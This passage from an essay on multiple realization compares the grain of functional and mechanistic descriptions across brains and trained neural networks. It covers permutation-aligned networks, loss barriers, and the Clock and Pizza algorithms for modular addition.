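Another objection from McGrath and Russin does affect the argument about grain. Suppose an artificial network had the same capacity for planning as a human. To keep a one-to-one match, Bechtel and Mundale would need a description of "brain areas" coarse enough to include parts of the network. "Prefrontal cortex" would then mean anything that does a certain job, whether it was made of neurons or silicon. McGrath and Russin call keeping the match this way a "pyrrhic" victory, because the prefrontal cortex would itself be multiply realized. This is a problem for the second row of the table above. If the human's and the octopus's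 brain activity share only the fact that they control food-seeking, the coarse description of the brain restates the description of hunger.

### What grain means for a mechanism

In another blog post, *What is "the grain problem"?* (2007), Aizawa orders psychological descriptions by grain, from vision to colour vision, trichromatic vision and normal trichromatic vision. Each is a kind of the one before. But he couldn't find an equivalent series for the brain. Going from the occipital lobe to the visual cortex to V1 picks out smaller parts rather than narrower kinds, since V1 is a part of the visual cortex and not a kind of visual cortex.

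Mandik suggested using both psychological and neural kinds. Seeing would correspond to neural processing beyond the retina, identifying an object by sight to processing in the "what" pathway, and identifying it by its colour to processing in visual area V4. Aizawa thought this made some sense, but that Bechtel and Mundale needed more. Their series would have to run from a description broad enough to include humans and octopuses to one narrow enough to pick out one person's hunger at one moment. Bechtel and Mundale also seemed to guarantee that every psychological description in the series would have a single neural counterpart, which Aizawa considered a surprisingly strong claim.

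The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf points out in *The functional unity of special science kinds* that even a perfectly matched grain would not guarantee this, because a function can correspond to several mechanisms described at the same grain, whether coarse or fine. His main example is lateral inhibition, in which strongly stimulated cells reduce the signals of their neighbours and so make edges sharper. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both use it. In the crab's eye, the inhibiting cells reach their neighbours through a seemingly random tangle of branches, and they also inhibit themselves. In the mammalian retina, the inhibition comes from horizontal cells, which have highly specific connections and do not inhibit themselves. The two eyes also use different chemical messengers. These are differences in the kinds of cell and how they are organized, so finding them does not require comparing the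 eyes molecule by molecule.

Weiskopf also describes simulations of a three-neuron circuit that controls part of a lobster's digestion. Prinz, Bucher and Marder varied the connections between the neurons and checked whether each version produced the right rhythm. About 20 per cent of the versions produced a broadly similar rhythm. Under a stricter standard that described the rhythm in finer detail, only 11 per cent of those still matched, but that left 452,516 different circuits.

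### How to choose a grain

Figdor notes that if we can freely choose any descriptions of function and structure, both multiple realization and the identity theory become trivial. So we need a way to choose the descriptions that doesn't settle the answer in advance.

The scientific practice that Bechtel and Mundale appeal to doesn't settle the matter. Neuroscientists identify brain areas by several criteria, including cell structure, connections and function, and Figdor points out that two areas can count as the same by one criterion and different by another. She also discusses the neuroscientist Richard Henson's proposal to assume a one-to-one match at some level and then test whether it holds. This is reasonable as long as researchers accept a negative result. If they move to another level after every failure until they find a match, no evidence could count in favour of multiple realization.

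Weiskopf answers that the grain depends on what we want to explain. Lateral inhibition is the standard explanation of Mach bands, the illusory light and dark stripes that people see at the edges of a gradual change in brightness, though Weiskopf notes that some researchers dispute it. To explain why an animal sees the bands, it may be enough to say that its eyes use lateral inhibition. To explain why the bands have a particular width or brightness, we need the details of how its cells inhibit one another. And if we want to know what sorts of mechanism could produce lateral inhibition, it makes sense to deliberately combine a coarse description of the function with a detailed list of mechanisms, even though Bechtel and Mundale would call this a mismatch.

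An explanatory purpose can still be vague, so we can also ask which predictions a description lets us make. Bechtel and Mundale defend the coarse grain of brain maps partly because it allows researchers to predict the effects of damage in other individuals and species. We can apply the same standard to function and mechanism separately, choosing for each the coarsest description that still lets us make the predictions a given question requires. We can then count how many mechanisms correspond to each function. Because we choose both descriptions before counting, the result could be one mechanism or several.

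Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that what a system has to do limits what it can be made of. Brain cells do more than send electrical pulses. They also respond to diffusing gases such as nitric oxide and to astrocytes, cells that help regulate the connections between neurons. If a description of mental function includes all these effects, very few things other than a brain could satisfy it. Cao accepts that an extremely fine description of function leads towards the view that only biological creatures can have minds like ours. But addition modulo 59 is a very narrow capacity, and for narrow capacities under restricted conditions Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realization, citing neural network models as relatively successful examples.

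### Where the two tests disagree

Polger and Shapiro's four conditions and the demand for matched grain often agree. A watch that runs slow and one that runs fast fail both tests for multiple realization, because a small difference in mechanism corresponds to a small difference in timekeeping. Under both tests, someone can also reject a case by dividing the shared kind, as Polger and Shapiro do with memory and Bechtel and Mundale do with hunger.

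But the tests can also disagree. A waiter's corkscrew and a double-lever corkscrew meet the four conditions. Someone who insists on matched grain could object that "draws corks" is a coarse description and "has one lever" is a fine one. Both are screws with levers when described more coarsely, and when described more finely they do slightly different things, since people use one hand on a single lever and two on a pair. On this view there is no multiple realization at either grain. I find this unconvincing for anyone who wants to know how corkscrews work, because a repairer needs to know the number of levers, while the number of hands doesn't affect whether the cork comes out.

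"Steel" and "aluminium" are broad categories, so it would be hard to object that describing one corkscrew as steel and another as aluminium is too fine-grained. But Polger and Shapiro exclude the pair because the difference in metal is irrelevant to how the corkscrews work. The lobster circuits are a less clear case. They still match under a strict description of the rhythm, so a finer grain doesn't rule them out, but many may differ only in the strengths of their connections. Condition (iv) could exclude those as ordinary variation within one kind of circuit.

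The tests give different results because they check different things. Matched grain is a requirement on descriptions. A comparison that violates it is poor evidence for multiple realization, but the two things may still have different mechanisms. The four conditions also require that a difference be relevant and greater than ordinary variation. It therefore makes sense to settle the grain first, when choosing S1 and S2, and then apply the conditions.

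### Behaviour and mechanism in trained networks

For a trained network, we can describe behaviour at several grains. From coarse to fine, we could record:

- the top answer to each ordinary input;
- all the logits for each ordinary input;
- all the logits for unusual inputs as well, such as an embedding halfway between those for 3 and 4.

We can also describe the mechanism from coarse to fine:

- the algorithm;
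- the circuits, meaning the groups of connected units that carry out each step;
- the individual units, including what each responds to and which others it affects;
- the exact weights.

Aizawa's question about grain has a clearer answer for trained networks than for brains. One description is finer than another if any two networks that match under the first also match under the second. For example, two networks with identical logits must have the same top answers, but networks with the same top answers can have different logits. Two networks with the same architecture and weights must also have the same algorithm, but networks with the same algorithm can differ in architecture or weights.

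This definition orders each list but doesn't determine which description of behaviour goes with which description of mechanism. If we matched descriptions that sort networks into exactly the same groups, each kind of behaviour would have exactly one kind of mechanism by definition, and multiple realization would be impossible. Matching descriptions by their number of groups has the same problem. Suppose there are three kinds of behaviour and three kinds of mechanism, and networks with the same mechanism always behave in the same way. Each kind of behaviour needs at least one mechanism of its own, so each has exactly one.

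The extremes don't help much either. If we describe a network's behavior by its top answers and its mechanism by its exact weights, nearly every new seed produces a new realization of addition, which is the kind of mismatch Bechtel and Mundale criticized. If we keep the exact weights but describe behavior by logits recorded to the last decimal place, two networks with different seeds will almost never match in behavior or in weights. That removes multiple realization, but it also prevents us from saying anything general about how networks add.

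Pairing top answers with algorithms avoids both problems, and it leaves the result open because different algorithms can give the same answers. Cao makes a related distinction between the form of an output and the process that produced it. According to Cao, people confuse the two when they argue that problem-solving must be multiply realizable because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or shows it on a screen. Similarly, two networks that both answer "2" to 58 + 3 may use different processes.

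Which pairing to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether an explanation of one network's logits also applies to another has to compare logits and describe the mechanism in enough detail to predict them. Someone who wants to know what happens when a unit is removed needs a finer description, because two networks can run the same algorithm but distribute the computation differently across their units. One may lose accuracy when a single unit is removed, while the other keeps its accuracy because several other units compute the same thing. The two networks could then count as the same if the question is how they add, but as different if it is how removing units affects them.

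## Reordered, rescaled and widened copies of one network

A network with two units can compute the absolute value of a number, which is the number without its minus sign. One unit passes on positive inputs, the other passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed, and the network adds the two:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

We can rewrite this network in several ways without changing any of its outputs. The simplest is to swap the two units, which changes only the order in which we list them. We can also double the first unit's input weight and halve its output weight, which gives $\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Any positive factor $c$ works, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, but a negative factor would make the unit active for negative $x$ instead of positive $x$.

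We can widen the network by splitting the first unit into two half-strength ones. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x) + \mathrm{ReLU}((1-\alpha)x)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

| Network | Units at x = 3 | Output | Units at x = −2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 0 | 3 | 0, 2 | 2 |
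| Swapped | 0, 3 | 3 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Rescaled | 6, 0 | ½ × 6 + 0 = 3 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| Split | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |

Larger layers allow far more copies. A layer of 512 units, the size of the ReLU layer in Model A, has 512 × 511 × … × 1 possible orders, or about $10^{1166}$. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total for three such layers at about $10^{3498}$, compared with at most $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) points out that reordering the attention heads of the language model GPT-2, together with the weights that read from them, moves the weights a long way but leaves every prediction unchanged. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks work differently.

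### The four conditions applied to the copies

Suppose the realized kind is the algorithm "take the positive part of x, take the positive part of −x, and add them", and networks are sorted in S2 by the operations their parts perform. All three copies then fail Polger and Shapiro's condition (ii), because they belong to the same kind as the original under S2.

If a finer S2 sorted networks by the order of their units, the size of their weights or the number of units, the copies would meet condition (ii) but fail condition (iii). For positive inputs, the output depends on the sum of each responding unit's input weight times its output weight. This total is 1 in all three networks: 1 × 1 in the original, 2 × ½ in the rescaled copy and ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 in the split one. The same goes for negative inputs. Any network of this form with both totals equal to 1 computes the absolute value, regardless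 of the order of its units or how they divide the totals.

The rescaled copy also shows that testing condition (iii) by changing one weight at a time can mislead. If we double only the input weight, the output for 3 becomes 6, so the weight is relevant by itself. But the two networks differ by two changes that cancel out, so a fair test has to make both changes together.

The split copy is harder to dismiss, because Polger and Shapiro count a corkscrew's second lever as a difference in mechanism, and an extra unit might seem to be one too. One reason not to count the extra unit is that we can divide the original unit's work between the two units in any proportion. If we shift the split from 50:50 to 90:10 and then to 100:0, we end up with the original network plus an idle unit, and the same explanation applies throughout. The second lever, by contrast, changes how the corkscrew braces against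 the bottle.

The extra unit matters to someone studying damage. Removing one half-strength unit reduces the output for an input of 3 to 1.5, while removing the original's first unit reduces it to 0. But if the behaviour in question is the response to damage, the two networks don't share it, so they fail condition (i).

### The same function with a skip connection

The absolute value of x also equals 2ReLU(x) − x. A network can compute it this way with one unit and a skip connection, which carries the input straight to the output. For an input of 3, the network computes 6 − 3 = 3, and for −2 it computes 0 + 2 = 2. This could be a new method or the old one rewritten.

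Since ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − x, one line of algebra turns the first formula into the second. This doesn't show that they describe the same algorithm, because any two correct formulas for the same function are equal, including formulas that everyone would regard as different algorithms.

An interchange intervention is more informative. We run each network on −2 but give the unit for positive inputs the value it had for 3. The original network now gives 3 + 2 = 5. The swapped and rescaled copies also give 5, and so does the split copy if we replace the values of both halves. The network with the skip connection gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, because its unit instead corrects the value −x that arrives through the skip connection.

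The two networks are a candidate case of different algorithms realizing one function. They meet condition (i) because both compute the absolute value, and they meet condition (ii) if S2 sorts algorithms by their intermediate steps. They meet condition (iii) because the steps that differ are the ones that produce the output, and condition (iv) because the outputs are identical.

An opponent could appeal to matched grain and say that both networks do the same thing at a coarser level, since both join two straight lines at zero. But the graph of the absolute value is two straight lines that meet at zero, so any network that computes it must do this, and the coarser description only restates the function. If we accept this choice of S2, the skip connection therefore seems to provide a second method, though the difference is very small.

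### Networks trained from different seeds

We made the copies above by hand, but networks trained from different seeds also have different weights, and some of that difference must come from the order of their units. The initial weights of every unit in a layer are drawn from the same distribution, so even if two training runs produce the same set of units, the order will almost certainly differ. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) reports that a layer often learns essentially the same features in separate runs, and that the runs differ mainly in the order of those features.

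Rahim Entezari and colleagues proposed a precise version of this idea in 2021. They conjectured that, with suitable reordering, we could move in a straight line from the weights of one trained network to those of another without passing through worse networks. They expected this to hold for most sufficiently wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.

The small network for |x| shows why order matters for this test. If we average its weights with those of the swapped copy, each input weight becomes the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, and the resulting network outputs 0 for everything. If we swap the units back before averaging, we simply recover the original. Researchers measure the damage with the loss $L$, a number that is larger the worse a network's answers are. Ainsworth and colleagues define the loss barrier between networks with weights $\Theta_A$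 and $\Theta_B$ as

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\Theta_A) + L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is how far we have moved from A to B. If the loss is the average error on the inputs 3 and −2, the barrier between the original and the swapped copy is 2.5, reached halfway. After we undo the swap, the barrier is 0.

Ainsworth and colleagues looked for the best reordering with a method called weight matching. It pairs units that have similar incoming and outgoing weights:

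1. Start with the units of network B in their existing order.
2. Pick a layer, keep the order of every other layer fixed, and find the order of this layer's units that makes B's weights most similar to A's.
3. Do the same for the other layers, and keep going through the layers until no change helps.

Step 2 is a standard assignment problem that computers can solve quickly and exactly. Finding the best order for all layers together is much harder, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that no known fast method could guarantee even a rough approximation. Their procedure can therefore stop at an order that isn't the best. But in a few trials where they had shuffled the units themselves, it recovered the exact shuffle after three or four passes through the layers. They also tried pairing units by their responses to training data, and a slower method that learns an order by reducing the loss of the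 averaged network.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between networks with three layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, weight matching removed the barrier between two ResNet20 image classifiers when they were 32 times wider than usual, but not at the usual width. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it reduced the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues also list failures with networks early in training, with some learning rates and with the ConvNeXt architecture.

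These results supported the conjecture better than the original evidence had. Entezari and colleagues had found that the barriers between separately trained networks resembled the barriers between one network and its own reordered copies. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that this resemblance could also occur if training produced several groups of networks, with barriers both between and within the groups. Ainsworth and colleagues used layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values, in their wide CIFAR-10 image classifiers. According to *BUMP* (2026), Jordan and colleagues later extended the results to networks with batch normalization and to networks without normalization.

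### What a vanished barrier shows

A barrier can vanish without weight matching, so removing one by matching doesn't necessarily mean that the units now correspond. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without matching them, and the averages were almost as accurate as the originals. Randomly reordering the units before averaging did little harm.

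This happens because most units in these networks were nearly inactive, and the active units of one network were mostly in different positions from those of the other. Averaging then puts the two networks side by side. Suppose a layer has four units. Network A computes |x| with the first two, network B computes it with the last two, and the unused weights are 0. Averaging halves every weight, so each pair of units contributes ½ × ½ = ¼ of |x|, and the merged network outputs ½|x|, which can be doubled to give |x|. Ito and colleagues likewise rescaled the merged network's outputs before measuring its loss.

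The merged network would work just as well if B computed |x| by a different method, because the two sets of units never interact. This kind of average is an ensemble. It combines the answers of two networks, so we cannot tell from it whether they reached those answers in the same way.

Ito and colleagues also found cases where matching reduced accuracy. With ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the averaged network lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy without matching and 5.1 with it, although the results varied considerably between merges. The effect depended on strong weight decay, a part of training that pushes weights towards zero. When they weakened it, large barriers returned for both kinds of image classifier they tested.

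This doesn't undermine all of Ainsworth and colleagues' results, because their networks performed much worse when averaged without matching, and an ensemble effect alone would have helped those averages too. A convincing alignment should therefore remove a barrier that remains when the units are ordered randomly, and the paired units should respond to the same inputs.

Comparing networks two at a time raises another problem, because if A runs the same algorithm as B, and B the same as C, then A must run the same algorithm as C. The weak version of linear connectivity in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) allows a different reordering for every pair, so it doesn't require one consistent way of lining up the units across networks. Theus and colleagues cite Ito and colleagues, who argued earlier that orders learned by reducing the loss may suit only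 the particular pair, while weight matching is more consistent across networks. Ainsworth and colleagues tested more than two networks by merging five trained on MNIST with different seeds. The merged network classified 98.3 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.5 to 98.7 per cent for the originals.

An alignment that passes these checks is good evidence that two networks run the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what the algorithm is. An explanation of what one unit does would then also apply to its partner. Like the swapped copies of |x|, the networks don't count as two realizations of that algorithm under the four conditions. But researchers usually calculate the loss on ordinary inputs, so the networks could still differ on unusual ones.

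### What a remaining barrier leaves open

If a barrier remains after matching, the search may just have missed a good order. Ainsworth and colleagues note that a wide network has so many possible orders that failing to find a good one could not realistically disprove the conjecture.

The networks may also differ by a trivial change other than reordering. If we average the original network for |x| with its rescaled copy, the first unit has an input weight of 1.5 and an output weight of 0.75. Their product is 1.125, so for an input of 3 the averaged network outputs 3.375 instead of the 3 that both originals give, and no reordering of the units would fix this.

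Transformers have a further freedom. Their layers communicate through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and some transformers normalize this list by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. Rotating the list, for instance from (3, 4) to (5, 0), doesn't change its length, and later layers can undo the rotation with their own weights. The individual numbers in the list therefore need not match one to one between two networks. Theus and colleagues compared transformers trained from different seeds and searched for rotations as well as reorderings:

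| Loss barrier | Plain averaging | Learned reordering | Learned reordering and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 model, book text | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

If the researchers had tried only reordering, they could have mistaken the barrier between the vision transformers for a difference in method. They also aligned vision transformers of two different widths, which extends the idea of the split unit to trained networks. They found paths without a barrier only when they chose mixtures closer to the wider network, because the loss rose noticeably near the narrower one. Splitting units is also only one way to get a wider network, and training one from scratch can lead to a different procedure, as it sometimes does in modular addition.

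In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), reordering reduced the barrier between two small language models with different seeds from 1.68 to 0.66, and also allowing sign changes reduced it to 0.42. The paper does not claim that the units fully correspond. The remaining barrier of 0.41 in the GPT-2 experiment does not show that those models use different algorithms, since a better search might reduce it further.

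Some weight changes leave a network's outputs the same only because of the data it receives. If every input to the |x| network were positive, its second unit would never be active, and we could set that unit's output weight to any value without affecting the results. Bürgin and colleagues study less extreme cases, in which inputs vary in fewer ways than the network's weights allow. For example, a unit that cannot receive one pixel of an image may be able to recover its value from neighbouring pixels. Two units can then behave the same way on all the inputs they receive, even though they would differ on others.

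Other evidence suggests that trained networks can differ in more than the order of their units. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes networks that began training with identical weights, apart from a perturbation to one of them, and then diverged. Their units started in the same order, and weight matching did not reduce the barriers between them. For the transformers tested, the best order that weight matching found was the existing one. Something other than order separated these networks, but we can't tell from the barriers alone whether it was a rotation, a different set of features or a different algorithm.

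Two small networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand show that even a slight difference can leave a barrier between networks. Each network takes two numbers between −1 and 1 and checks whether the first is negative and the second positive. Network A tests the second number in its first layer and the first number in its second layer, and network B does the reverse. Working through the weights shows that their outputs are identical for every permitted input. Each of the two layers has two units, so the units can be ordered in only four ways, and none removes the barrier.

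If an algorithm is a strict sequence of steps, these networks run different algorithms. But the order of the two tests never affects the answer, so under condition (iii) the reversed order is hard to count as a second way of realizing the check. To understand network B, someone who understood A would only need to learn that B does the same tests in the opposite order. A barrier could also separate two networks whose tests had nothing in common, so researchers have to work out what each layer computes to tell these cases apart.

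## The Clock and Pizza networks for modular addition

Researchers have worked out in some detail what each layer computes in networks that add modulo a prime number. Many of these networks place the numbers evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and add them by adding their angles. With 59 numbers, neighbours are about 6.1° apart. To add 58 and 3, we add their angles, 353.9° and 18.3°. The sum is 372.2°, which is one full turn plus 12.2°, the position of 2.

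Consecutive numbers need not be neighbours on the circle. If each number sits 17 places after the previous one, the numbers go round the circle 17 times before they return to 0. The frequency $k$ is how many turns they make, and the number $a$ lies at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$. A network represents this position by the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$.

### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, were the first to describe the Clock procedure in a trained network. They trained a one-layer transformer with standard attention and 512 ReLU units to add modulo 113, and showed it only 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network adds in three steps:

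1. The embedding table turns $a$ and $b$ into points on the circle.
2. The attention and ReLU layers multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$ and combine the products into the point for $a+b$:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The last weights compare this point with the point for each possible answer $c$, which gives the logit:

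$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The logit is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer, but with one circle the margin is tiny. Modulo 59 at frequency 1, the answers just above and below the correct one score 0.994, only 0.006 less. Networks get a larger margin by adding up the logits from several frequencies. If we add a second circle at frequency 17, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.73, because an answer close to the correct one on one circle is further from it on the other.

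The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the ReLU layer with simple formulas, each built from products of waves at a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. When they instead removed the directions that carry the five frequencies from the layer's output, the network did worse than uniform guessing. These interventions are stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a formula can fit a network's activity without describing anything the network uses.

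### Clock networks with different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the main one only in their seed. All of them ran the Clock, but at different frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies (modulo 113) |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

In each of the four new networks, removing the listed frequencies from the logits made performance worse than chance, while removing all the others improved it.

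On a single circle, changing the frequency only relabels the numbers. Suppose a network adds 14 and 15 modulo 59 at frequency 17. Since 17 × 14 = 238, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 59, the network puts 14 where a frequency-1 network would put 2. Similarly, it puts 15 where a frequency-1 network would put 19. Adding the two angles gives position 21, which is where the network puts 29, the correct answer. This works for any frequency $k$ from 1 to 58 because multiplying by $k$ preserves sums: $ka + kb = k(a+b)$.

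When networks use several circles, relabelling doesn't account for all the differences between them. It multiplies all of a network's frequencies by the same number, so it can't turn a network with three frequencies into one with four. Checking the possible multipliers for the four-frequency networks (seeds 1, 3 and 4) shows that none turns one network's frequencies into another's, even if we treat a circle and its mirror image as the same. These networks therefore rank the wrong answers in different ways.

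If we compare only top answers, the difference in frequency fails condition (iii). Changing the frequency in the embedding table alone would ruin the sum, but a fair test makes all the matching changes too, as with the rescaled unit in the |x| network, and the top answer is then still correct. If we compare logits, frequency matters because it affects how far each wrong answer's logit is below the correct answer's. But this is ordinary variation among networks that run the Clock, and it fails condition (iv), like the two analogue watches in the APA Blog that differ only in the length of their minute hands. The same explanation covers all five networks once we substitute each network's list of frequencies.

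The list still matters for some predictions, such as the effect of removing frequency 42, and for attempts to align networks by reordering their units. A unit tuned to frequency 14 in the main network has no counterpart in the network from seed 1, so no reordering could match the two networks. A loss barrier between them would therefore not be evidence that they use different procedures.

### The Pizza

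Model A can add the two embeddings but has no easy way to multiply their coordinates. Zhong and colleagues found that it uses the midpoint between the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The second factor gives the midpoint's direction, which is at half the angle of the answer. The absolute value of the first factor gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, and when that factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre.

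Three pairs that add up to 29 modulo 59 show how this works at frequency 1. The midpoint of 14 and 15 is at 88.5°, close to the edge of the circle. The midpoint of 0 and 29 is in the same direction but very near the centre. The pair 44 and 44, which adds up to 88 and so also leaves 29, has its midpoint at 268.5°, directly opposite the other two. The midpoints for any one answer all lie on one line through the centre. The region closer to this line than to any other answer's line is a pair of opposite slices, which gave the procedure its name.

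To get from the line to the answer, the network doubles the angle. Doubling 88.5° gives 177°, and doubling 268.5° gives 537°, which is 177° after a full turn. That is the position of 29. Networks can double an angle with absolute values, using the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

which is exact at multiples of 45° and never off by more than about 0.17. Each absolute value needs only two ReLU units, like the small network for |x|. After doubling, the network compares the result with each possible answer, as the Clock does, and the logit is

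$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For the correct answer 29, the two procedures score as follows:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 14 + 15 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0 + 29 | 1 | 0.027 |

For 0 + 29, the correct answer's lead over the nearest wrong answer in the Pizza network shrinks to 0.00015, because 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other on the circle. A little noise could then change the answer. Other circles help because the two numbers are closer together on some of them. At frequency 17, for instance, the correct answer to 0 + 29 scores 0.44.

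*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by testing every possible input, which confirms what the layer computes but doesn't explain how. Zhong and colleagues did look inside one related network that has no attention. In that network, 44 units handle the first circle, and as the input moves around that circle, their weighted sum closely follows a wave at twice the frequency. Real networks therefore use a more elaborate sum than the two absolute values above.

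Model A also has a backup for pairs on opposite sides. Each of its three main circles comes with an "accompanying" circle at twice the frequency. On that circle the midpoint already points in the direction $w(a+b)$, up to a reversal, so the network doesn't need to double anything. Zhong and colleagues describe its logit by a formula that simplifies to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The accompanying circle gives the correct answer a score of 0.999 for 0 + 29 but −0.994 for 14 + 15, so it works best where the main circle fails. Removing all three accompanying circles from the trained network only lowers accuracy from 100 to 99.7 per cent. In a similar network early in training, removing just one lowered accuracy more, from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form early to compensate for the main circles' weakness and that weight decay later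 makes them less important.

### Telling the two apart in trained networks

A Clock multiplies the inputs' coordinates, so the effect of a small change to one input depends on the other, whereas a Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. Zhong and colleagues measured this difference with gradient symmetricity. For 100 random combinations of two inputs and an answer, they calculated how the answer's logit responds to small changes in each embedding and averaged the similarity between the two responses.

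Their other measure, distance irrelevance, uses the fact that a Pizza's logit for the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. It compares how much the correct logits vary among pairs with the same difference $d = b - a$ with how much they vary overall:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d} \mathrm{std}(\text{correct logits of pairs with difference } d)}{\mathrm{std}(\text{all correct logits})}$$

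Here std is the standard deviation and $p$ is 59. If the difference between the inputs fully determines the correct logit, $q$ is 0. The two networks score very differently:

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Model A fits the Pizza closely. Its gradient symmetricity probably falls just short of 100 per cent because its attention step also passes on the second embedding alone. Model B fits the Clock less well. For an exact Clock, the gradient similarity is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages zero over all pairs, well below Model B's 33 per cent. Distance irrelevance, $q$, is undefined for an exact Clock, because every correct logit equals 1 and $q$ becomes zero divided by zero. Model B's correct logits do vary, but mostly with $a+b$. Zhong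 and colleagues hadn't expected this, and they suggest that the last step of the network is slightly imprecise. A high distance irrelevance is therefore a sign that a network doesn't run the Pizza, but not direct evidence that it runs the Clock.

The accuracies in the table come from an intervention. Zhong and colleagues replaced the embeddings with simplified ones that kept only some of the circles. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. (A footnote gives Model A an accuracy of 99.7 per cent with its three main circles, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the 91.4 per cent. Either way, Model A falls short of 100 per cent and Model B doesn't.)

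With each of Model A's three circles isolated in turn, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2 per cent of the variance in the model's logits, and the Clock formula about 75.5 per cent.

### Why variance explained is not enough

A figure of 75 per cent is not good evidence for the Clock, because an exact Pizza would produce a similar figure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and fitted the other formula to them. Each formula explained 81 per cent of the variance in the other's logits. They overlap this much because the Pizza's logit is the Clock's multiplied by a factor that is never negative. This factor averages $2/\pi$ and its square averages ½, so the shared variance is $(2/\pi)^2 / \tfrac12 \approx 0.81$.

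This doesn't undermine the result for Model A, where the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance, far more than it could explain in an exact Clock. Likewise, the main network of Nanda and colleagues can't be an exact Pizza, since the Clock formula explained 95 per cent of its variance. In another of their networks, trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, the Clock formula explained only 63.9 per cent, and on that figure alone the network could be using either procedure. But the Clock's terms explained 94.1 per cent of the variance at the ReLU layer, which settles the question in favour of the Clock.

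Sager and colleagues faced this problem because they wanted to know whether different learning rules lead to the same algorithm. A learning rule here is the method that calculates and applies the weight changes during training. Their networks added modulo 31 and had two ReLU layers and no attention. With ordinary training, the Clock's terms explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the logits, so they used two further checks:

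- They added the Pizza's terms to the fit. In an artificial Pizza this would raise the explained variance by 0.19, but in their networks it never raised it by more than 0.0012.
- They measured distance irrelevance, which was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network of the main comparison.

Both results count against the Pizza algorithm. The Clock's terms left 43 per cent of the variance unexplained, and neither result accounts for it. But this remainder correlated only weakly between seeds (0.235), so Sager and colleagues see little evidence that the networks share a second procedure.

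Agreement across seeds was the standard for how similar two networks should be to count as running the same algorithm. The logits of networks that differed only in their initial weights had a correlation of 0.446. Correlations between networks trained with different learning rules ranged from 0.427 to 0.467, so these networks agreed about as well as those trained with the same rule.

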